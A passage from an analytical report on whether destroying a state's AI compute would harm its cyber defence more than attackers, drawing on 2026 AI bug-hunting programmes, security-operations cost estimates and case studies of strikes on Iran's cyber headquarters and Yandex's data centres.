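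## Would the loss of compute harm cyber defence more than attack?

The first premise of the case for a strike applies to defence as well as attack. Destroying a rival's data centres might leave its networks less well guarded, but only if the defenders need inference when an attack comes. Some defensive work does need it, but much of cyber defence stays in place after the computers that helped produce it are destroyed.

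### Work that lasts and work that has to continue

Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, the flaw stays fixed whether or not any AI model is still running. The same is true when engineers redesign a program to rule out a whole class of attacks. In early 2026 Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for ways to attack its Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly tried a technique that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design in a way that blocked every attempt and requires no AI inference.

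Monitoring, by contrast, has to be continuous, because yesterday's monitoring does little against an intruder who arrives today. Many large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts watch records of logins, network traffic and running programs for signs of an intruder. They sort the alerts (triage), investigate the suspicious ones and respond, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen password. If AI does most of this work and then stops, alerts start piling up the same day.

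Each repair to a software flaw lasts, but the search for flaws has to continue because programmers keep writing new code and attackers keep finding new flaws in old code. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a page about the company's defensive products, describes defence as a continuous loop of listing software, finding flaws, checking them and repairing them. OpenAI sells the models that run this loop, so it gains if the loop never ends, but software does keep changing. A strike that stopped the loop would delay later repairs but leave earlier ones in place.

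### The proof-of-work argument

Defenders have to protect every system they own, while an attacker needs only one way in. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives this as the reason attackers have had the advantage until now. If an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of getting into each of a company's 100 systems, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. To reduce that to 10 percent, the company has to cut the chance for each system to about 0.1 percent.

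Breunig (April 2026) turned this into an argument about compute in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, comparing security to the proof of work system that some cryptocurrencies use. In that system, computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and whoever does more calculation tends to win. Breunig argued that defenders now similarly have to use more tokens looking for flaws in their software than attackers will. Breunig's evidence was AISI's test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

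Breunig put the cost of one such attempt at $12,500. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this estimate priced every token at the model's output rate, and that AISI later priced runs with the cheaper Opus models at about $85. Lower prices help both sides, so they don't refute the argument. A bigger weakness is that The Last Ones tests an attack on a network deliberately built with a way in, not how many unknown flaws a defender finds by spending more.

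Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, objected that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough calculation always solves a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually stops finding anything new, and after that it is limited by its intelligence. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when several separate mistakes combine. A weak model may guess at one of the mistakes, but it won't work out how they fit together, however many tokens it uses.

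A simple formula shows what this would mean:

F = B × (1 − e^(−M/k))

F is the number of flaws found after M searches, B is the number this model can recognise in this code, and k sets how quickly new finds run out. After 3k searches, the defender has found 95 percent of the flaws the model can find. A hundred times more compute could add only the remaining 5 percent, while a better model raises B.

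Firefox's record in 2026 fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Firefox CTO Bobby Holley called the defects "finite" and said defenders could finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But in November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of the 81 may be in newer code, and the older models might have found others with more searching.

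The disagreement affects how much a strike would hurt defenders. If Breunig is right, a defender who loses compute starts falling behind attackers at once. If Sanfilippo is right, a defender who has already searched its code thoroughly with the best available model loses little until the code changes or an attacker gets a better model, and a month may pass without either.

### The defender's advantages

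A software company has the source code of its own products, while outsiders often have only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. This advantage is limited because attackers can also read open-source code, which underpins 70 to 90 percent of modern software, according to an estimate cited by OpenAI.

Defenders gain more from sharing fixes. One search for flaws in a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the resulting patch. Breunig expects companies that depend on the same open-source code to benefit from each other's spending. But an attacker can also use one flaw against many targets, so popular software attracts more attacks as well as more protection.

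Countries also benefit from fixes made abroad to software they share. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the private mailing list for reporting its security flaws had become almost unmanageable because different researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. This duplication suggests that if one country's researchers lost their compute, researchers elsewhere would find many of the same flaws. Nobody abroad will find and report flaws in software that only one government or army uses.

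Defenders also have older tools that don't need a large model. The most important is fuzzing, which runs on ordinary processors and feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it crash. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, shows how much such tools could still contribute when competing teams combined them with language models.

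Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final held in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges built from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Two teams relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used language models only in supporting roles.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The average cost was about $152 per task, which could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it or assessing somebody else's report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of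 which $82,000 went on language models, so ordinary computing took more than three-quarters of the money.

The contest suited fuzzers because nearly all the challenges came with ready-made entry points for them. Language models have also improved greatly since then. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that Claude found kinds of logic errors in Firefox that fuzzers had not uncovered. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a serious flaw in code that people inside and outside the company had already fuzzed extensively. A defender who had to go back to older tools would still catch many crashes but would miss flaws that rivals with working models could find.

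### Does more spending improve an investigation?

Most research on the value of extra inference has studied attack. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested both attack and defence with the same kind of agent and set budgets in dollars. For attack they used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that require the agent to recover hidden text. For defence they used BOTS v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's security records after a website defacement and a ransomware infection, then answers 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points.

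Each agent tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. To see how much the higher limit helped, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting any success that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The table compares the scores under the two limits.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 limit | Cybench, $2.10 limit | BOTS v1, $0.80 limit | BOTS v1, $2.10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
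| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS v1 with a spending limit of $4.20. Its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. It made 4,938 tool calls in that run, while Opus 4.8 scored 20 points higher with 603. Kassianik and colleagues think extra money helps an attacker explore further and recover from false starts. An agent investigating an incident often spends it on more searches after missing the important clue.

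The finding that extra spending did not meaningfully improve defence rests mainly on DeepSeek v4 Flash. GPT-5.5 gained more from the larger budget on defence than on attack, although it had little room left to improve on Cybench. BOTS v1 is also old and public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions, with no records to search, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 percent of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0 percent. A separate limit on run length cut short 14 of DeepSeek v4 Flash's 93 attempts at the $4.20 spending limit, which may have lowered its score.

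Even if the finding holds, it concerns only the compute used per investigation. A security operations centre's total compute also depends on how many investigations it runs, and that number can be very large. Opus 4.8 cost about $0.31 per question, including paid lookups. If 1,000 large organisations each had AI investigate 10,000 alerts a day at that price, they would together spend about $3.1 million a day. That would rent roughly 59,000 accelerators at $2.20 an hour, compared with the 136 or so needed for the basic campaign of 10,000 break-ins.

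The figure of 59,000 is probably too high, because developers charge for more than hardware and most alerts don't need a full investigation. If each organisation investigated only 100 alerts a day, 590 accelerators would be enough. But continuously defending a whole country could still take far more compute than an attack on it, even if no single investigation takes much.

### What AI patching programmes achieved in 2026

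AI made finding software flaws much faster in 2026, but fixing them still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes. Companies that repaired their own software moved fastest. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports OpenAI's claim that users of its Codex Security tool had logged more than 500,000 findings as fixed across 30,000 codebases. That total probably includes many minor problems.

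Open-source projects were much slower to patch flaws because they often depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 of them and knew that maintainers had patched 629.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger. Part of the gap may come from fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. The article also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had checked 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws.

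Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source software, has experts check the findings and also develops patches. OpenAI says the programme has identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted.

Losing compute might slow the repair of software flaws less than it slows their discovery. An early analysis by the security company Tuskira found that Anthropic's programme was finding about 25 verified flaws a day while maintainers fixed about 1.5, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). If Anthropic had lost 90 percent of its compute and discovery had fallen in proportion, it would still have found 2.5 flaws a day, more than maintainers were fixing. Maintainers also have more than 4,000 unpatched reports from Anthropic. Losing compute would slow repairs more where AI writes and tests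 the patches.

Defenders temporarily lost access to some AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both for all customers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month. The government lifted the controls after about three weeks, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

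Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reports on an open letter in which 54 security specialists called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders. They also said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and a Chinese Kimi model, could find insecure code equally well. Defenders could switch to those models in June 2026, but a strike on a country's compute might leave every model that ran there in short supply.

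### A month with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a state loses 90 percent of its AI compute for 30 days, while people elsewhere keep finding flaws in the software it uses. An IBM executive expected about 66,000 new entries in public lists of flaws in 2026, or 5,500 a month, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Google's count for August was nearly twice that monthly figure. Most of these flaws would not affect the state's important networks, so suppose that 100 serious ones do, arriving evenly over the month.

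The number of flaws still open at the end of the month depends mainly on how quickly organisations repair them. A Red Hat executive quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* estimated that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites research that puts the average for serious flaws in applications at about 55 days. If the average repair takes T days and each open flaw has the same chance of repair every day, the share still open at the end of the month is (T/30) × (1 − e^(−30/T)).

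| Average repair time | Flaws still open after 30 days, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 17 |
| 40 days | 70 |
| 55 days | 77 |
| 80 days | 83 |

The harm from a strike grows as defenders get better at using AI. If losing AI raised the average repair time from 40 days to 80, the number of open flaws would rise from 70 to 83 in networks that were already exposed. If organisations had used AI to cut repairs to 5 days and then fell back to 40, their open flaws would rise much more, from 17 to 70.

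Attackers can now exploit unpatched flaws quickly. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. According to Crosley, by September an Anthropic researcher had done something similar for $20.40, using a Chinese model and the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser. Anyone whose compute survived could do this throughout the month.

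Monitoring would get worse much sooner. An organisation whose AI had been investigating 10,000 alerts a day could investigate 1,000 with a tenth of the compute, and human analysts might manage another 1,000. Over the month, 240,000 alerts would go unexamined. If simple rules could rank the alerts so well that the top fifth contained four-fifths of the real intrusions, the organisation would miss a fifth of them. If the ranking were no better than chance, the organisation would miss four-fifths.

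The organisation can recover some of this loss by keeping its records and having AI search them once compute returns. The search might reveal an intruder still hiding in the network, but it would be too late to stop one who had already erased files.

| Defence | During the month |
|---|---|
| Patches and design changes already in place | Hold |
| Extra login checks and secure settings | Hold |
| Fuzzers and detection rules on ordinary servers | Keep running, but miss attacks that need a model to recognise |
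| Patches written abroad | Keep arriving, though staff may install them more slowly |
| AI searches of the state's own software | Mostly stop |
| AI triage and response | Shrink to about a tenth, unless they get priority |

A government could direct the surviving compute to power companies, telecoms networks and the armed forces, but supplying its own cyber units would be easier. Those units already take its orders and might need only a few hundred accelerators, whereas thousands of private organisations would compete for defensive compute, which they buy from many different companies. A strike would therefore probably harm defence more than attack in a country that relied heavily on AI for monitoring. It is unclear how many organisations already rely on AI that much.

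### Who gains from weaker defences?

Weakening a rival's defences does not by itself protect the striker from retaliation. The striker benefits only if it or someone else attacks while those defences are weak.

A striker with a cyber offensive ready could benefit greatly. If the loss of AI monitoring cut the defenders' hourly chance of noticing an intruder from 10 percent to 2 percent, the AI agent in the earlier 15.4-hour illustration would succeed about 73 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. A strike on compute makes more sense as preparation for the striker's own cyber attacks than as a way to limit the rival's.

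Criminals and other states could also exploit the rival's weakened defences. Ransomware in the rival's hospitals would hurt the rival without serving much military purpose, and the rival might blame the striker. A strike on the United States would also interrupt American programmes that find flaws in software used worldwide, delaying some of the fixes that the striker's own networks need.

The striker's best opportunity might be to gain access that lasts beyond the month. An intruder who got in while most alerts went unchecked could still be there after the data centres reopened, unless the defenders went back through their records and found the break-in.

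## Did bombing Iran's cyber headquarters in 2026 stop its cyber retaliation?

The closest real test of bombing a state's cyber forces came on 4 March 2026, when Israel said it had struck the cyber headquarters of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces separate from the regular army. The strike did not stop Iran's cyber retaliation. A week later, hackers who probably worked for a different part of the Iranian state erased nearly 80,000 devices at an American company. By April, American officials were accusing the Guard Corps itself of breaking into industrial equipment in the United States.

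Israel hit a command post rather than a data centre, so the case is mostly about the fourth premise, that people, stored capability and compute elsewhere cannot make up for what a strike destroys.

### The first twelve days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, cites reports that watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras helped Israel time the strike that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. About four hours after the attack began, Uren writes, the Iranian government shut down the country's internet, as it usually does during unrest. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that connectivity fell to between 1 and 4 percent, according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks*.

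On 2 March, Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's hackers had played no meaningful part in the war. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future said the groups it tracked had "gone almost entirely dark" (full article in CU Times, 2026). The exceptions were false claims and a few brief, failed disruptions.

Israel announced its strike two days after that report. The target was a large compound in eastern Tehran. *IDF strikes major Iranian security compound in eastern Tehran* (2026) reports Israel's claim that the compound also housed the headquarters of the Guards as a whole, their foreign operations arm and the Basij militia. Israeli officials said they wanted to reduce Iran's ability to conduct cyber operations and coordinate attacks, according to RANE, a risk intelligence company. Miller writes in *Israel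 says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters* that it was unclear how much damage the bombs did or whether they hurt anyone. The war was in its fifth day, so the cyber staff may well have already left.

Early on 11 March, attackers took over an administrator's account at Stryker, a Michigan company that makes medical equipment. They used the company's device-management software to erase nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to a source cited in Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000. Stryker said the attackers had used no malware, but the US Justice Department later called the incident a destructive malware attack.

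The Soufan Center's *Cyber Operations as Iran's Asymmetric Leverage* (2026) reports that some hospitals temporarily stopped transmitting patients' vital signs. It also cites current and former American officials who thought the incident was probably the most significant wartime cyberattack ever on the United States. That comparison covers few cases, because the country has fought few wars against opponents able to attempt such an attack.

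### How complete was the silence?

The reports of silence in early March mainly concerned the state's own hacking units, while independent sympathisers were active from the start. Unit 42 counted more than 60 pro-Iranian activist groups that mobilised within hours of the first strikes, according to the Soufan Center, though nobody could verify many of the groups' claims. Leslie counted only 17 active pro-Iranian groups, so the two companies must have used different definitions. Axios' *Hackers join U.S. and Israel's fight with Iran* reports that a pro-Russian group joined Iranian activists on 2 March to target Israeli defence and municipal organisations.

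Iran's state hackers also claim attacks and publish stolen data under the names of invented activist groups, known as personas. Handala, the best known, was active even in the first days of the war. JISS's *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, a study from an Israeli think tank, reports that Handala announced cyberattacks on the first day and claimed targets in Jordan. On about 1 March, according to the Justice Department, someone used a Handala email account to send death threats to two people, one of them in the United States. Two days later, Handala claimed to have broken into an Israeli security institute.

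Some of these claims were false or exaggerated. Handala said it had identified 50 Israeli pilots who had bombed Iran, but an Israeli researcher found that the data was old, came from a job-search website and didn't necessarily describe pilots. Still, threats and leaks continued throughout the supposed silence, although there was no confirmed attack that did serious damage before Stryker.

Spying continued too. RANE reports that by 4 March, Iranian hackers were known to have tried to compromise surveillance cameras in the region. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions evidence that hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry were inside the networks of American and Israeli companies. Spies try not to be noticed, so a lack of visible attacks is weak evidence that a cyber force has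 stopped working.

### Does Handala belong to the ministry or the Guards?

Israel said it had bombed the Guards' cyber headquarters. If the Guards run Handala, its attack on Stryker a week later shows that they could still do serious damage after the bombing. If Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security runs Handala, the attack shows only that a service other than the one Israel bombed could do such damage.

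The evidence linking Handala to the ministry is much stronger. On 19 March the Justice Department seized four websites that it said the ministry controlled, including Handala's. The FBI had linked the four through shared sites for leaking data, Iranian internet addresses and a common way of operating. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) attributes Handala to a ministry-affiliated group it calls Void Manticore, partly because the data-wiping software used under Handala's name shares code with software used under two other personas. One of them, Homeland Justice, claimed attacks on Albania's government in 2022.

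DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026) reached the same conclusion with high confidence after examining government reports, internet records and archived posts. The Record reports that an American reward notice named both the hackers and an Iranian IT company with deep ties to the ministry.

A third view is that Handala operates independently of Tehran. Klepper (2026) describes the group this way in the Associated Press article *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long*, but gives no evidence.

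Handala's apparent link to the Guards comes from a Telegram channel said to be affiliated with them. In June the channel named Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as Handala's commander, according to Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026). Panjaki was a senior official in the ministry, so the claim, if anything, supports the view that Handala belongs to the ministry. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, has only low to moderate confidence that Panjaki ran Handala, because no government or other primary source has confirmed it.

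The two services are easy to confuse because both use activist personas. The Guards' best-known persona, CyberAv3ngers, claimed attacks on American water utilities in 2023. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* reports that within months the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command for directing the operation. Greig's *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* reports that in September 2026 the State Department listed the groups it said were controlled by the head of that command. The list includes CyberAv3ngers but not Handala.

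The Stryker attack is therefore weak evidence of how badly the strike hurt the Guards, but it does show that the ministry could still attack under bombardment. Israeli strikes reportedly killed Panjaki in the first days of the war. If he did supervise Handala, the unit carried out its most damaging attack within about two weeks of losing its commander.

### Explanations for the lull

Analysts had already reported a silence two days before the headquarters strike, so the strike can't have caused it, though it might have prolonged it among the Guards' hackers. On 17 March the Soufan Center judged that American and Israeli strikes had degraded some of Iran's most advanced hacking, especially by the Guards. That judgement covers two weeks of attacks on leaders and infrastructure, and nobody has isolated the effect of the headquarters strike.

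The internet blackout fits the dates much better, since it began on the first day. Leslie called it a major reason for the lack of attacks from inside Iran, and Unit 42 thought it was probably hindering state hackers. However, The National (2026) reports that the blackout spared the leadership and other officials, and some state hackers may have been among them. Others had satellite internet. Since an earlier shutdown in January, Check Point Research had seen the kind of activity it links to Handala coming from Starlink connections. After the war began, Handala's operators also struggled to hide their location and sometimes connected to victims directly from Iranian IP addresses. The blackout seems to have made hacking slower and riskier, but not impossible.

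Uren says the Iranian government imposed the blackout, which would make the lull partly its own doing. Shah considers it unclear whether Iran, the United States or Israel caused the blackout. A state planning to strike a rival's cyber forces could not count on the rival cutting off its own hackers.

The deaths of leaders also fit the timing, but they began on the same day as the blackout, so the two effects are hard to separate. Shah suggests that losing cyber commanders may have hurt Iranian operations, but that operators have enough autonomy to limit the harm.

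Another possibility is that Iran's cyber forces were already weak. Leslie counted more than 130 active pro-Iranian groups around the time of the war with Israel in June 2025, compared with 17 in March 2026, though the blackout may have made the later count too low. Hamid Kashfi, an Iranian security researcher living abroad, said the state's methods had stagnated for years and that Western security companies had exaggerated the threat to sell their products. Iran had also failed to retaliate meaningfully in 2025. This helps explain why Iran did less than many people expected, but not why state units became quieter within days.

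Finally, Iran may have been waiting. Shah says Iran could have been saving an advanced capability for the right moment, but thinks practical constraints are more likely. Attackers also need time to prepare. In another recent intrusion that Check Point Research attributes to Handala, the hackers had probably gained access months before they destroyed anything. If the same was true at Stryker, they could have attacked sooner and chose not to. Handala said the Stryker attack was revenge for a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab and for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies, though these may not have been its real reasons.

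The blackout and the disruption of command are the most likely causes of the lull, and Iran's cyber force was already weaker than its reputation suggested. Deliberate delay could also explain part of the gap before Stryker, but there is too little public evidence to say how much.

### What the Guards' hackers did next

On 7 April American agencies warned that hackers backing Iran had broken into programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment at sites such as ports, power plants and waterworks. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, said the hacking had disrupted operations and cost victims money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the warning concerned Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

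The warning came 34 days after Israel announced the headquarters strike. The break-ins must have happened before the warning, so the strike could have prevented disruptive attacks by the Guards for about five weeks at most, and it may not have prevented any.

A two-week ceasefire began at about the same time. Handala said it was postponing attacks on the United States but would continue against Israel.

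The largest wave of attacks came in July. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 American water and wastewater systems that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The hackers most often reached controllers that owners had connected directly to a mobile modem. In some attacks on industrial controllers, hackers changed the equipment's instructions so that it could become unsafe while operators' displays looked normal, according to a government advisory described by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

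Authorities did not at first say who was behind the water attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that it would be a shock if Iran wasn't responsible, partly because it had recently attacked similar targets. Slowik, an analyst who tracks foreign hackers, attributed the attacks to the Guards' cyber command. Greig reports that American officials have since accused Iran of breaching more than 100 entities in at least 12 states.

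The damage was small given the number of targets. Kaiser said attackers had disrupted operations in very few cases. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes one incident reported that summer, in which officials near Atlanta briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed.

By September the State Department was offering $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, who allegedly leads the Guards' cyber command. The command, which Israel bombed in March, evidently still had a chief and several hacking groups. But it could have rebuilt its offices in those six months, so this is little evidence of how well it worked in the weeks after the strike.

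Handala also remained active, at least in public. American authorities seized its websites on 19 March, and it had a new one by the next day. In September it claimed to have broken into the phones of about 700 people linked to Israel's security services, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Siyonist rejimin gizli yüzü ifşa oldu*. In October it claimed to have stolen 150 gigabytes of Israeli court and police records, though Yeni Şafak's *Iranian group Handala claims theft of 150GB of Israeli data* reports no confirmation from Israel. In November it threatened to attack Israeli power plants and desalination facilities, according to Tehran Times' *Handala warns Israelis of 'life without water and electricity'*. These later claims are better evidence that the persona survived than that its hackers could still carry out an attack like the one on Stryker.

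State personas have also become harder to separate from sympathisers. DomainTools found that MrDarkRoot, another online persona, acknowledged on 30 September that Handala had given it information to distribute. Persian-language media also repeated unverified claims of attacks on industrial sites in three American cities.

### Why the attacks continued

Much of what Iran's hackers needed was outside Iran. *Pre-Positioned Access*, a paper by the security company Centripetal, found that most of the servers it linked to Iranian hackers were hosted by companies in Europe and the United States. It also describes how the hackers gained access to networks in early 2026, before the war. Bombing Tehran could not destroy those servers or remove that access. The hackers still needed to connect to the servers, but a satellite connection was enough.

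Some of the hackers may also have been abroad, where they could carry on whatever happened in Tehran. This is clearly true of the Russian groups and probably of many sympathisers. It explains Handala's continued activity less well, because the connections from Iranian addresses suggest that at least some of its operators were still in the country.

Iran's loose control over its cyber units probably did more to keep the attacks going, because units that already know their targets and have permission to attack them depend less on a headquarters. The Soufan Center connects Iran's resilience to its "mosaic" defence doctrine, which spreads authority so that units can keep fighting after their leaders die. Citing the attacks after Panjaki's reported death, Miller-Osborn concludes that Handala's unit is a standing institution that doesn't depend on one person.

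The simplicity of the attacks also made them hard to stop. The Stryker attackers needed control of one administrator's account, and many water systems had left their controllers exposed to the internet. Destructive attacks on well-defended targets take months of preparation, as Shah points out, and bombing could interrupt that work. A supporter of the headquarters strike could therefore argue that it prevented worse attacks. The attacks up to April were, in Klepper's words, "high in volume but low in impact". But Iran's retaliation had also been weak in 2025, so the low impact alone isn't good evidence that the strike worked.

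This case is therefore evidence against the fourth premise. People, access and tools survived a bombing campaign that killed senior leaders, and a near-total blackout slowed the hackers only temporarily. However, data centres might be harder to replace than an office, and Iran's hackers were not relying on them.

### How much did Iran's hackers use AI?

The attacks themselves show little evidence of AI use. Check Point Research found one script for deleting files that, judging by its structure and detailed comments, Handala's developers probably wrote with AI's help. The script is short and simple enough that a model could have written it with a few thousand tokens, and running it requires no inference.

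Otherwise, Handala's operators worked mostly by hand. They moved between computers using ordinary remote-access software, and sometimes deleted files by selecting them and pressing delete. In one attack they used at least five of their own machines at once, which suggests a small team working in parallel more than AI agents.

Shah listed a rise in detected AI use by Iranian hackers as something to watch for later in the war. Reports of AI use by Israel are clearer. Omer Benjakob, an Israeli journalist quoted by Axios, said Israel's targeting had used, or very probably used, advanced data processing that most people would call AI.

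Iran's hackers may have used more AI than investigators found, and their use may have grown since the spring. But there is no public evidence that these attacks needed large-scale inference, so we can't use this case to predict how strikes on compute would affect a cyber force that does need it. If Israel had destroyed every AI accelerator in Iran on 4 March, the attack on Stryker would probably still have happened a week later.

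## Did strikes on Yandex's data centres in 2026 stop hostile automated activity?

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit servers at three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Some hostile automated activity from Russia seems to have stopped for a day or two, but there is no good evidence that much of it stopped for longer. In the best-documented case, the operators switched to other companies' servers almost at once.

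### Three data centres in four days

Reports disagree about the dates and order of the strikes. According to Yandex's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026), drones hit Sasovo on the night of 7 to 8 October, Kaluga on the morning of 9 October and Vladimir on the night of 11 October. Kyiv Independent's *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* dates all three strikes between 9 and 11 October, and UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* says Kaluga was hit first.

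Yandex's dates are the most credible because they match the drops in traffic. Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, saw requests from Yandex's search network drop by about 35 percent after the Sasovo strike. Requests then fell to 99 percent below the previous week's level at around 00:30 UTC on 11 October, according to LBC's *Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres lead to dramatic drop* (2026). That was 3:30 a.m. in Moscow, which probably explains why some reports say the Vladimir strike came on the night of the 10th.

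The Sasovo and Vladimir data centres shut down completely, while Kaluga lost several modules. Sasovo had tens of thousands of servers and two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Vladimir had the third. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that the first strike alone caused problems for Russian Railways, banks and online shops. After the third, more than 80 services on Yandex's cloud platform had faults, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). One of them lets other companies' software use YandexGPT, Yandex's language model.

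President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes as a "mirror-like" response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, which had damaged sites belonging to at least eight companies since 23 September. Ukraine's stated reason was therefore closer to punishing Russia than to limiting its cyber operations. The idea that the strikes had silenced Russian bots came later.

### The story of the silent bots

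On 12 October Zelensky told the Warsaw Security Forum that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots. A Polish minister also said the country's internal security service had told him of a radical decline, but nobody published the data. According to NV's *Удары по Яндексу и боты. Что показали 75 тысяч сообщений*, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said anti-Israeli activity of Russian origin had fallen by 60 percent, but he did not explain how anyone had measured it.

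The Journal's *Debunked* reports that Zelensky's office later said he had been referring to the atmosphere on social media, not a fall in bot activity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the speech.

Much of the confusion came from the word "bot". It can mean a fake social media account, but Cloudflare uses it for any program that requests web pages automatically. Most of Yandex's bots were crawlers, which read websites so that its search engine can list them. A genuine Cloudflare chart showed requests from Yandex's bots falling sharply, and people took it as proof that propaganda accounts had gone offline.

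A second popular chart seemed to show a sharp fall in activity around Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Klein and Metzger point out in *Angriffe auf russische Rechenzentren* that a Czech member of the European Parliament posted the chart on 11 October, although its data ran to 15 October. The politician told them he had no independently verifiable data.

In the Lawfare article *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) argues that much of the supposed confirmation that the bots went quiet was people describing how social media felt. DiResta, who studies disinformation at Georgetown University, also complains that platforms now share less data, which makes such claims harder to check. Researchers like her have an obvious interest in regaining that data, but its absence equally hinders anyone trying to prove that the bots did not go quiet.

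### Where the automated traffic went

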